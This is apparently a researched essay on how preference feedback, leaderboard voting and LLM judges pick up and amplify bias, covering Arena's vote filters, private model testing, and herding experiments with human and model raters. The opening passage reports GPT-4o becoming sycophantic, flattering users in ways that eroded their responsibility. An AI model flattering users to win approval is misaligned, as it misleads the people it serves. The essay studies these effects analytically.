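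By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

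We can't tell from this account how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI combined several changes and called its explanation an early assessment. But it shows how a model can go wrong without herding. If most people privately prefer flattery, their independent ratings will favor flattery too, and collecting more ratings won't help. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review article, summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that sycophantic answers made users trust and prefer the AI more but made them less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with other people.

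If OpenAI had kept the update, later ratings might not have corrected it, because users can only reward a blunt answer if the model still gives one. Similarly, in van de Rijt's experiment with pairs of options, the weaker option held its lead only when the better one could disappear from the screen. But OpenAI reversed the update within days, so the episode doesn't show what several rounds of such feedback would do.

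### How a small bias can grow

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, that traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. In the first experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on the answers. New participants then did the same task, but after answering they saw the model's answer and could change their own.

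| Who judged | Sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before working with the model | 49.9% |
| The same people, while working with the model | 56.3% |
| The same people, in their last block with the model | 61.4% |

The figures for the new participants count only their first answers, before they saw the model's answer for that set of faces. They had gradually learned the model's bias, rather than just giving in to its answer each time. They also changed their answer 33% of the time when the model's answer differed from theirs. In a separate experiment, people who saw no other answer changed theirs only 4% of the time.

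The model exaggerated the bias because it learned from noisy answers. The first group was right only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot instead trained the model on accurate labels with a tilt of 3 percentage points toward "more sad", it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. When they used random labels with the same tilt, the model answered "more sad" every time. The faces contain no clue to a random label, so the best strategy is to always give the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time.

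Lucky early votes can add noise to the labels in preference data. If the early voters also share a slight taste, a model may rely on that taste more heavily because it can learn little else from the labels. A reward model might turn a 53% preference for agreeable answers into a small difference in score, but continued training toward higher scores could still make a model habitually agreeable.

The researchers also ran a version without AI. People who had studied the first group's answers called 54.8% of new sets "more sad", which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another group then worked with those people's answers and did not become more biased. The model had less influence when the researchers presented it as another person, so part of the difference between the versions with and without AI came from what people believed they were seeing.

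The researchers did not retrain the model on the new participants' answers, so the experiment did not complete the loop. The participants also saw the model's verdict on the question they were answering, so the results apply more directly to labelers who see an AI's opinion while they work than to ChatGPT users, who rate an answer without seeing a suggested rating.

### Labelers who see suggestions

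Some labeling tools now show annotators an AI's analysis. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle personal information, 599 annotators compared pairs of responses. On the same page, they saw an AI-written comparison of which pieces of information appeared in each response and which appeared in only one. The interface also warned annotators when their answers seemed contradictory, such as preferring a response they had marked as the only one to leak sensitive information. They could dismiss these warnings.

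Both features could catch oversights, especially in long responses. The comparison is less intrusive than the verdicts in the faces experiment because it lists differences without choosing a winner. But if it leaves out an important detail, everyone who judges that pair may miss it, and more annotators won't cancel the error. The researchers could measure the effect by hiding the comparison from a random half of the annotators and comparing the two groups' choices.

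*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Community Alignment project collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least 10 people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

Agreement among annotators wouldn't prove that they judged independently. Ten people who asked the same chatbot would probably agree more than ten who made up their own minds. Telling annotators not to ask anyone could discourage this, but it wouldn't prevent it or show how often it happens.

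Even independent annotators can choose only from the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, nobody can express a preference for the religious one.

The researchers had 21 language models answer everyday questions, generating each response separately, as is usual. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Asking for diverse responses together gives annotators a wider choice, which keeping their judgments independent can't do alone.

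## Public leaderboards built on votes

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts and choose between two unnamed models' answers, whereas paid annotators judge responses a researcher gives them. Arena then reveals the models' names, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count toward the ranking. The site draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat.

Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena keeps those votes out of the ranking. A third option is to chat with a single model. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the votes since May 12 (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). These battles bring in longer and harder prompts, but they start after the visitor has talked to a model they picked by name. Arena found that models from the same company as the earlier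 answers had an advantage, as did the model on the left. It now estimates both advantages and corrects the scores for them.

The company advantage may come entirely from writing style rather than reputation. Someone who opened a chat with a Claude model probably likes how Claude models write, and a related model will continue in a similar style.

### What hiding the names leaves open

Each pair of text answers normally gets only one vote, so nobody can copy an earlier vote on the same answers. Hiding the models' names also stops voters from checking which one ranks higher. But voters may still recognize a model by its style. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of answers on Arena. Two versions of the same model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike than an average pair of models, and models from different generations at the same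 company were 0.8 to 0.9 more alike. Regular users could recognize these similarities, although the study didn't test whether they do. Recognition would help a famous model only if voters guessed right fairly often, because a wrong guess would credit its reputation to another model.

Publicity for one model can affect blind votes on others by changing who visits and what they ask. On August 26, 2025, Arena added a Google image model nicknamed "nano-banana" to two of its leaderboards. A week later, Arena reported that the extra traffic had brought requests to generate images into its vision arena, including in battles between models that couldn't do so. It removed those battles from the leaderboard calculation.

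The prompts also change gradually. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model unusually good at Russian would have gained points over that period even if neither the model nor voters' tastes had changed.

Arena also usually gives public models equal chances of appearing, but it can show new and leading models more often, according to the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on April 30. Appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's score. A model that wins 54% of its battles should win about 54% whether it has 2,000 votes or 20,000. The extra votes make the score more precise and give the model's maker more data.

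### Filters and weights

Arena doesn't count every blind vote equally, and it discards some of them. The table lists the main changes since July 2025.

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Stronger filter for chats in which users try to learn a model's identity | Removes less than 4% of votes |
| July 14, 2025 | Stronger limit on votes from the most frequently repeated prompts | Removes about 10% of votes |
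| July 23, 2025 | Less weight for battles of a kind that appears often | Wider margins of error and more ties in the ranking |
| September 17, 2025 | Filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns | No figure |
| September 18, 2025 | "Preliminary" tag for models that Arena tested before their release | No figure |
| January 13, 2026 | More consistent use of the filters across all votes | Minimal changes in the rankings |

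The identity filter uses a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?" It can't detect a voter who recognizes a model by its style. The limit on repeated prompts applies to the most common 0.5% and keeps a popular riddle from counting thousands of times.

The filter for unusual voters is harder to assess, because Arena says it removes people who vote arbitrarily but gives no threshold. If the filter treated frequent disagreement with the majority as a sign of arbitrary voting, it would also remove some honest dissenters. The remaining votes would then show more agreement than existed among the voters, much as they would after herding.

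The weights matter when a model does much better against some opponents than its score implies. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against one rival and 40% against another of equal strength. If it meets the first rival 900 times and the second 100 times, it wins 58% overall. Giving each pairing equal weight brings the figure to 50%, but half of that result then depends on only 100 votes, so reweighting widens the margins of error.

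Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. If a company later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it.

Between May 12 and October 26, 2026, Arena recorded no further changes to how it counts text votes. Its Agent Arena, launched on June 4, relies less on votes and ranks AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again.

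### Voting in company

When Arena launched its video leaderboards on August 6, 2025, several people could vote on the same pair of videos. The comparisons took place on Discord, a chat platform, where other members could see the prompt and both videos. The models' names appeared after two votes, and Arena counted only the votes cast before that.

Arena didn't say whether the second voter could see the first person's choice. Even if every second voter copied the first, a pair could contribute no more than two votes, so one opinion would have been counted twice rather than starting a cascade. Arena also published a separate ranking based only on votes by the prompt's author. Comparing the two rankings could have given only weak evidence of social influence, because they could also differ if other voters misunderstood what the author wanted. On March 10, 2026, after moving the battles to its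 website, Arena announced that only the prompt's author could now vote.

The French government runs compar:IA, a similar site for blind comparisons, which opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 7, 2026, and that about 89% of its prompts were in French. After giving feedback, visitors see the models' names and an estimate of the energy the answers used.

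People also use compar:IA in schools and workshops. More than 1,400 potential facilitators have signed up for the materials for Les Duels de l'IA, a workshop format in which participants discuss the models' answers together. If a group talks before voting, one confident participant can sway the others even though nobody knows which models they are judging. Visitors don't need an account, so it would be hard to tell afterwards which votes came from the same room. Labeling workshop votes as they are cast would let researchers compare them with votes from people working alone.

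The French leaderboard combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to individual messages. Someone who approves of three messages and then votes for the model that wrote them has expressed one opinion four times. Counting these as four independent opinions would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

### What a small push is worth

On November 22, 2026, the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard had scores from 1,501 to 1,527, a span of 26 points. Suppose that something unrelated to quality, such as a familiar style, raises a model's win rate from 50% to 54%. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula around gives the value of that push:

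400 × log₁₀(0.54/0.46) ≈ 28 points

This would lift the tenth model into first place. A push to 52% would add about 14 points and move it to third.

The calculation assumes that the push applies to all of the model's battles, that its opponents are as strong as it is, and that no other model benefits. It also treats a tie as half a win. A leading model often faces weaker opponents, so it starts from a higher win rate, and the same change adds more points. Going from 75% to 79%, for example, adds about 39 points. If all ten models got the same push against weaker opponents, their order would stay the same. The calculation shows how sensitive the ranking is, but it isn't evidence that such a push occurs.

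More votes reduce random error but not consistent bias. If a model faces equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, its margin of error is about 22 points after 1,000 votes, 7 after 10,000 and 2 after 100,000. A 28-point bias would still shift the score by 28 points after 100,000 votes, and the narrow margin would make the wrong score look reliable.

The formula is less accurate for closely related models. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model split as if the score gap were 1.37 times as large. With a 28-point gap, the better version would therefore get about 55.5% of the votes instead of the 54% the formula predicts. When they corrected for this, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

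*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* cites a 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues, who found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. A rough calculation shows how this could happen when two models are almost level. Suppose the two leading models each have 10,000 votes, win about half of their battles and are one rating point apart. Removing 29 of the second model's defeats would close the gap. If all the removed defeats were against the leader, about 15 would be enough, because each removal would also take away one of the leader's wins.

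Those votes have to be chosen for their effect, since removing 29 votes at random would hardly change the ranking. The finding is therefore a reason to treat models with nearly equal scores as tied, but it doesn't mean the whole ranking is arbitrary. People could also try to change a ranking on purpose, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that preference-based evaluations are vulnerable to this.

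### Private tests and unequal sampling

A company can test several versions of a model on Arena under codenames and release the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, examined data on 2 million battles. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic labs.

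The highest of several scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and each gets 1,000 votes. Chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest score will be about 22 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues reported larger gains from a simulation, but gave inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In its published response, Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation for equally good versions gives 14 points in that case, much closer to Arena's figure.

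If the versions really differ, choosing the highest scorer also tends to select a model that Arena's visitors like better, which Arena considers a benefit of testing. The lucky part of the score should fade as new votes arrive. A lucky lead of 14 points at 3,000 votes would fall to 7 points at 6,000 votes and to 1.4 points at 30,000.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much scores vary. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points for each, overlapped. They did, so the gap is not evidence that Arena measured either copy badly. But a company that can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of random difference. Publishing only the higher score would have put the model 8.5 points above the average of the two.

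The other main complaint was that Arena sampled models unequally. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

The two sides also gave different figures for the share of data that went to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

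Companies whose models appear in more battles get more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. To test how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, using 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On a test of 500 Arena prompts, the copies' win rates against one of Meta's models were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve, so the training seems to have made them better at Arena's kind of question.

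Arena replied that the test used a language model as the judge instead of human votes. This limits what the experiment shows about the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that the test's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate how much a model gains from training on similar prompts.

If the data does help, it creates cumulative advantage among companies. A leading model appears in more battles, which gives its maker more data for building another model that Arena's visitors will like and that is therefore more likely to lead. This differs from herding because it would happen even if every visitor voted independently. Blind voting can't prevent it, but sampling models more equally or sharing the data more widely could. Singh and colleagues thought companies were probably using the data this way, though they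 didn't observe it. Large companies also have more money and researchers, so they might lead without Arena's help.

Retiring older models can also change the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation, they had four models compete while the questions shifted from one type of task to another. One model beat one of its rivals 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. When they retired that rival before the shift, the final ranking of the four models changed. They chose these win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't measure how large it is on Arena. It does show that the timing of a retirement can make a ranking path-dependent, even though the order of the votes doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry calculation.

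Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena's 2026 policy still lets companies test several versions, and Arena shares the results of unreleased models only with their makers. It does keep a public list of retired models, as it said it would.

### Voters who become harder to please

Voters can also change in the same direction without seeing each other's votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports on 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or select "both are bad".

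| Measure, for unchanged pairs of models | Change per month |
|---|---|
| Share of "both are bad" votes | +1.71 percentage points |
| The same share, following individual voters over time | +1.90 points |
| The same share in newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 points |
| Share of ties | No clear change |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes, in 2024 | 0.00 points |

On average, 17.1% of votes on these pairs were "both are bad". Fourteen of the pairs appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

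The researchers conclude that the share increased because voters came to expect more as AI models improved. Harder questions don't seem to explain the increase. The share still rose by 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts. Changes to the website don't explain it either, since the share also rose between redesigns.

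The change seems to have been gradual. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next. The votes can't show what people had used or heard elsewhere, so some of the change could come from social influence outside the site, such as friends complaining about AI. But it isn't herding on Arena, because voters there couldn't see anyone else's verdict.

The ranking was more stable than the verdicts. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won about 66.5% of decisive votes, with no clear trend. The margin of error over that period was ±1.9 percentage points, so there could still have been a change worth about 15 points on the leaderboard.

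Harsher verdicts can also shrink the gaps between scores if a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as the study's own ratings do. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of decisive votes while the share of votes that are decisive falls from 64% to 50%, which would take about seven months at the rate seen in 2024. The gap between the two models would fall from about 75 points to 58.

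Developers can correct for rising standards by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. Suppose "both are bad" votes rise from 20% to 28% for a product, and from 15% to 23% for pairs of unchanged models over the same months. The product probably hasn't become worse, because the rate for the unchanged pairs also rose by 8 percentage points.

The researchers tested this method on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they measured the monthly change on pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average increase from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The same problem affects training data that labels single answers as acceptable or unacceptable, since a label from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than one from 2024. Choices between two answers seem less affected.

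### Do names change people's votes?

Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of whether seeing a model's name or leaderboard rank changes how people vote on its answers. Hiding names is a sensible precaution, but the size of the effect it prevents is unknown.

The closest evidence is an experiment, described by the Russian university HSE, in which people compared human and AI answers to real questions on subjects from politics to programming. Participants who didn't know who had written the answers tended to prefer the AI's. When the researchers told them which answers came from an AI, their preferences shifted significantly toward the human ones.

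Other results are less clear. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which people rated texts more highly when they believed human experts had written them, but knowing that an AI was involved made little difference. A general dislike of AI text would also affect both answers in an Arena battle, so these results don't show whether people would favor a famous model over an obscure one.

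Experiments with LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters, can't settle whether names shift people's votes. The results also vary, with names shifting the judges' votes strongly in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) but only slightly in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

Arena could test how seeing model names affects votes by showing the names in a small random share of ordinary battles and leaving those votes out of the ranking. The votes it already collects on named models aren't a fair comparison with blind votes, because visitors choose those models themselves and may already have a favorite or ask questions that suit it. For one pair of evenly matched models, about 2,500 decisive votes with names and 2,500 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of four percentage points. Showing the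 models' ranks to a third group would test the effect of the leaderboard.

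## AI models as raters

Language models now do much of the rating that paid annotators used to do. An LLM judge normally has no memory of earlier requests, so it can copy earlier verdicts only if they are in its prompt.

Developers often include earlier ratings or other cues in an AI judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, point out that judges score outputs for preference learning, and that an old score can stay in the prompt when a judge assesses a revised answer. A developer may also ask for 30 verdicts in one request to save money, so the judge can see its first 29 when it gives the last. Other prompts include a count of other judges' votes or the name of the model that wrote the answer. One judge may label a whole dataset, so a tendency to copy would affect far more labels than one easily influenced human annotator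 could.

### Music Lab with language models

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues published a version of Music Lab in which language models replaced the listeners. They tested 13 models separately and created 17 worlds for each. One was an independent world of 1,440 simulated raters, and the other 16 were influenced worlds of 720 raters each. That makes 12,960 raters per model and 168,480 in total. Each rater had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite music genres.

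The researchers generated 48 new songs with the music model Suno, so that neither the songs nor their popularity could be in the raters' training data. Each rater saw all 48 titles, picked exactly four, read their lyrics (about 150 words each, with no audio) and answered yes or no on whether to recommend each song. Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next rater in the same world began.

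In the eight worlds with weak influence, raters saw the counts, but the titles were in random order. In the eight with strong influence, the most recommended songs came first, and this was stated in the prompt. The counts stayed visible while raters read the lyrics.

The main measure was how far the recommendations in an influenced world diverged from those in the independent world:

D = sum over all songs of p × log(p / q)

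Here p is a song's share of recommendations in the influenced world and q is its share in the independent world. The logarithm measures how much a song's share grew or shrank, and multiplying by p gives more weight to songs that ended up popular. If every share stays the same, D is 0.

Suppose 60% of independent voters in the bolt thread choose heat and 40% choose oil. If influence raises heat's share to 80%, D is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms. If influence instead reverses the split, to 40% heat and 60% oil, D is about 0.08. The Gini coefficient would be the same after this second change, because the votes are as unevenly split as before. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count so that D would stay finite when a song had no independent recommendations.

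All 13 models diverged significantly from their own independent worlds. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people in Music Lab did under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. The ratio is smaller under strong influence probably because people, unlike most of the models, also favored songs near the top of the list.

The ninefold figure may exaggerate the difference in herding. Even without counts, the models' recommendations were much more unequal than people's downloads, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 against 0.19. Some songs therefore started with very small shares, and D is sensitive to small starting shares. A song that rises from 1% to 10% adds 0.23 to the sum, while one that rises from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46.

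The gap was smaller for unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between worlds. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Under strong influence, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people.

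### Early choices and correction

The table compares the models with the people in Music Lab. It shows how strongly a song's appeal and its share among the first 30 raters each correlated with its popularity in the influenced worlds.

| Who rated | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
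| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Early and late raters would agree to some extent even without any influence, since 720 copies of one model tend to choose alike. This similarity may explain much of GPT-5's result, because its choices also stayed close to the independent ones. It can't explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, a small model whose later raters reproduced the early ranking almost exactly and largely ignored the songs' appeal.

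More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, divergence had a rank correlation of −0.85 with scores on an index of general ability. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models also diverged less than the others, but they scored higher on the index (32 on average, against 11), so the experiment can't show whether reasoning itself reduces herding.

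Rankings did not always correct themselves, even when the models resisted influence. Human rankings had moved toward the independent ranking in almost every world. The models' rankings moved toward it in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This doesn't prove permanent lock-in, because strong copiers correct early errors slowly and these worlds stopped at 720 raters.

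When raters picked 12 songs to read instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. An AI judge comparing two answers has both in its prompt and doesn't need a count to decide what to read, so counts may distort its verdicts less than they distorted these recommendations.

The comparison with people is rough, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. People listened to music and downloaded as many songs as they wanted, while the models read lyrics and assessed a fixed number. The prompt also asked what the rater would recommend to others, which made it reasonable to consider what others liked. A person choosing a free download had less reason to do so.

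Each world contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed group would do. It also left out the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The most capable model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the trend continues, newer models should herd less on a task this simple, but it's hard to predict reliably how much less from 13 models that also differ in many other ways.

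### Peer answers in the prompt

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave multiple-choice questions mainly to GPT-4o mini, then repeated each question with an answer attributed to a peer. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer gave the answer the model had ranked second, 29% when the peer gave the answer it had ranked last, and 3% when the peer agreed with it. Changes were most common when the model's confidence was low in its own answer and fairly high in the peer's.

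On factual questions, the model changed its answer more often when peers gave reasons (30%) than when the prompt only reported how many peers chose each option (22%). It also changed its answer more often when the peers who disagreed came first. Telling the model to "be stubborn" made no difference on hard factual questions, where it changed 55% of its answers with or without the instruction.

Cho and colleagues also found that peer influence can make a group more accurate. They tested groups of five copies of a model on difficult questions and counted a group as right only if all five gave the right answer. The table adds the share of unanimous answers that were right, which is the second column divided by the first.

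| Group of five | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step, saw no peers | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| Saw peers' answers, in a random format | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| Saw peers' answers in the most persuasive format, with reasons | 54% | 29% | 54% |

The groups got more answers right when their members saw peers' reasons than when they worked alone, but their agreement became a much weaker sign that they were right. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because separate raters tend to agree on the easier questions. Still, a developer who keeps only the labels on which all raters agree would get cleaner data from raters who hadn't seen each other's answers.

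*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of 576 simulations of social behavior, objects to this kind of experiment. It argues that a prompt such as "10 others chose A" isn't real interaction, because one model is reacting to a number the researchers supplied. Models may also recognize a classic psychology experiment and produce the textbook result. Six recent models identified what a simulation was meant to study in 65% of cases.

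The reviewers reran the study by Cho and colleagues as a round-table discussion, in which the model had to infer its peers' opinions from what they said. The model changed its answer less often, and in some set-ups the herding vanished. Overall, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high in the original version as in the discussion, equivalent to changing 40% of answers rather than about 30%. That still leaves room for considerable influence. The discussion also made the peers' opinions harder to detect, which alone may explain why the model copied them less.

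The objection is strongest when such a result is treated as evidence about human society, which is the review's main concern. It is weaker for LLM judges, because a real judging system can put that kind of count in a prompt. The experiment by Hashemi and colleagues also meets the review's definition of interaction, which includes reacting to an environment that others have shaped. The counts came from earlier raters' choices, so each rater changed what the next one saw. Some models may have recognized Music Lab and acted out its famous result. But the most capable models, which would presumably recognize it most easily, herded least.

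### Do model names sway LLM judges?

Three studies seem to disagree about what happens when a judge learns who wrote an answer. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* reports the largest effect. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote blog posts on ten topics. All three then judged the posts, which were labeled with the true author's name, a false one or none. The name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, whichever model had written it.

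The study reports shifts of up to 50 percentage points in how often a judge picked a post as the best, though the largest shifts it details are closer to 40. Claude, for example, preferred its own posts 60% of the time when they carried its real name, 47% when no names were shown, and 18% when they carried Gemini's name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of both reputation and writing style in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences, then scored the sets on a seven-point scale. The labels named no model and said only that a set was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than sets labeled as another model's, and which model had actually chosen a set made no difference.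 Compared with their scores without labels, six of the ten judges scored sets higher when they were labeled as the judge's own and lower when they were labeled as another model's.

In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered questions from practicing doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers. With names hidden, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other models did. When the researchers repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the true names showing, this self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions.

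| | Blog posts | Story ingredients | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Real model names, true or false | "Your own" or "another model", true or false | Real model names, all true |
| Judge's task | Pick the best of three and score each | Score one set at a time | Rank eight answers |
| Writing style visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reported effect of labels | Up to 50 points on choices, up to 12 points out of 100 on scores | 0.43 points on a seven-point scale | Self-preference down by 0.094 positions |

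Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Asking judges to pick a winner magnifies small shifts in their scores. If two posts deserve 80 and 79 points, a two-point penalty on the better one for an unpopular name reverses the choice every time. When judges gave scores instead, the effects in the first two studies were similar in size. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, compared with a maximum of 12% for the blog posts.

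The medical study's measure can't detect the effect of a reputation that all judges share, because it compares the rank a judge gives its own model's answer with the ranks the other judges give it. If the name "Claude" raised an answer by one place with every judge, including Claude, those ranks would all move together and the measure wouldn't change. The small drop is good evidence that names don't add much self-preference when judges rank long written answers, but it doesn't show how much names change the rankings themselves.

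Style may explain why the labels increased self-preference for the story ingredients but not for the medical answers. A judge reading a full answer can already respond to familiar wording and structure, so a name adds little, but a list of prewritten sentences doesn't give the judge those cues. Consistent with this, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference without labels after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and dropping two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

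Hiding names from LLM judges is therefore worthwhile, as it is with human voters, but most of their self-preference remains. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in *Who Judges Matters*. In 9,312 comparisons, judges from four model families favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did.

### Judging separately or in sequence

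An earlier score for the same answer can sway an AI judge even when that score carries no information. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a randomly chosen failing score for the earlier version. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed.

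In the models that the researchers examined more closely, the effect differed little between a very low earlier score and one that was nearly a pass, which doesn't quite match the proportional copying of the mixed model. The judges may have been reacting to the fact that an earlier attempt had failed. The researchers never showed them a passing score, so we can't tell from this experiment whether praise would have raised their scores. Warning the judges to ignore the earlier score did not remove the effect.

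The researchers found the same problem in a company's classification data, where people had already established the right labels. When the judge saw a wrong earlier label, it changed 10% of its correct judgments to match. In this way, an early mistake in preference data could survive several rounds of checking, with each round seeming to confirm it.

An AI judge can lean away from the verdict it just gave on a different item, which is a contrast effect rather than herding. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked three models to accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single request, and repeated this 200 times in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6% of proposals that came right after an acceptance and 73.0% of those that came right after a rejection.

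Part of the gap would exist even if the judge had no memory of its earlier decisions, because each proposal appears only once and an acceptance leaves one fewer good proposal in the list. With 30 proposals, this can account for up to 1/29, or 3.4 points, of the observed 6.4-point gap. But when Li and Ding adjusted for the quality of each proposal, an acceptance still made all three judges less likely to accept the next proposal.

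The judges were also stricter in some requests than in others. For GPT-5.4 mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical request would have about a 75% chance in a lenient one and 25% in a strict one. The same strictness affects all 30 verdicts in a request, so they contain less information than 30 verdicts from separate requests would.

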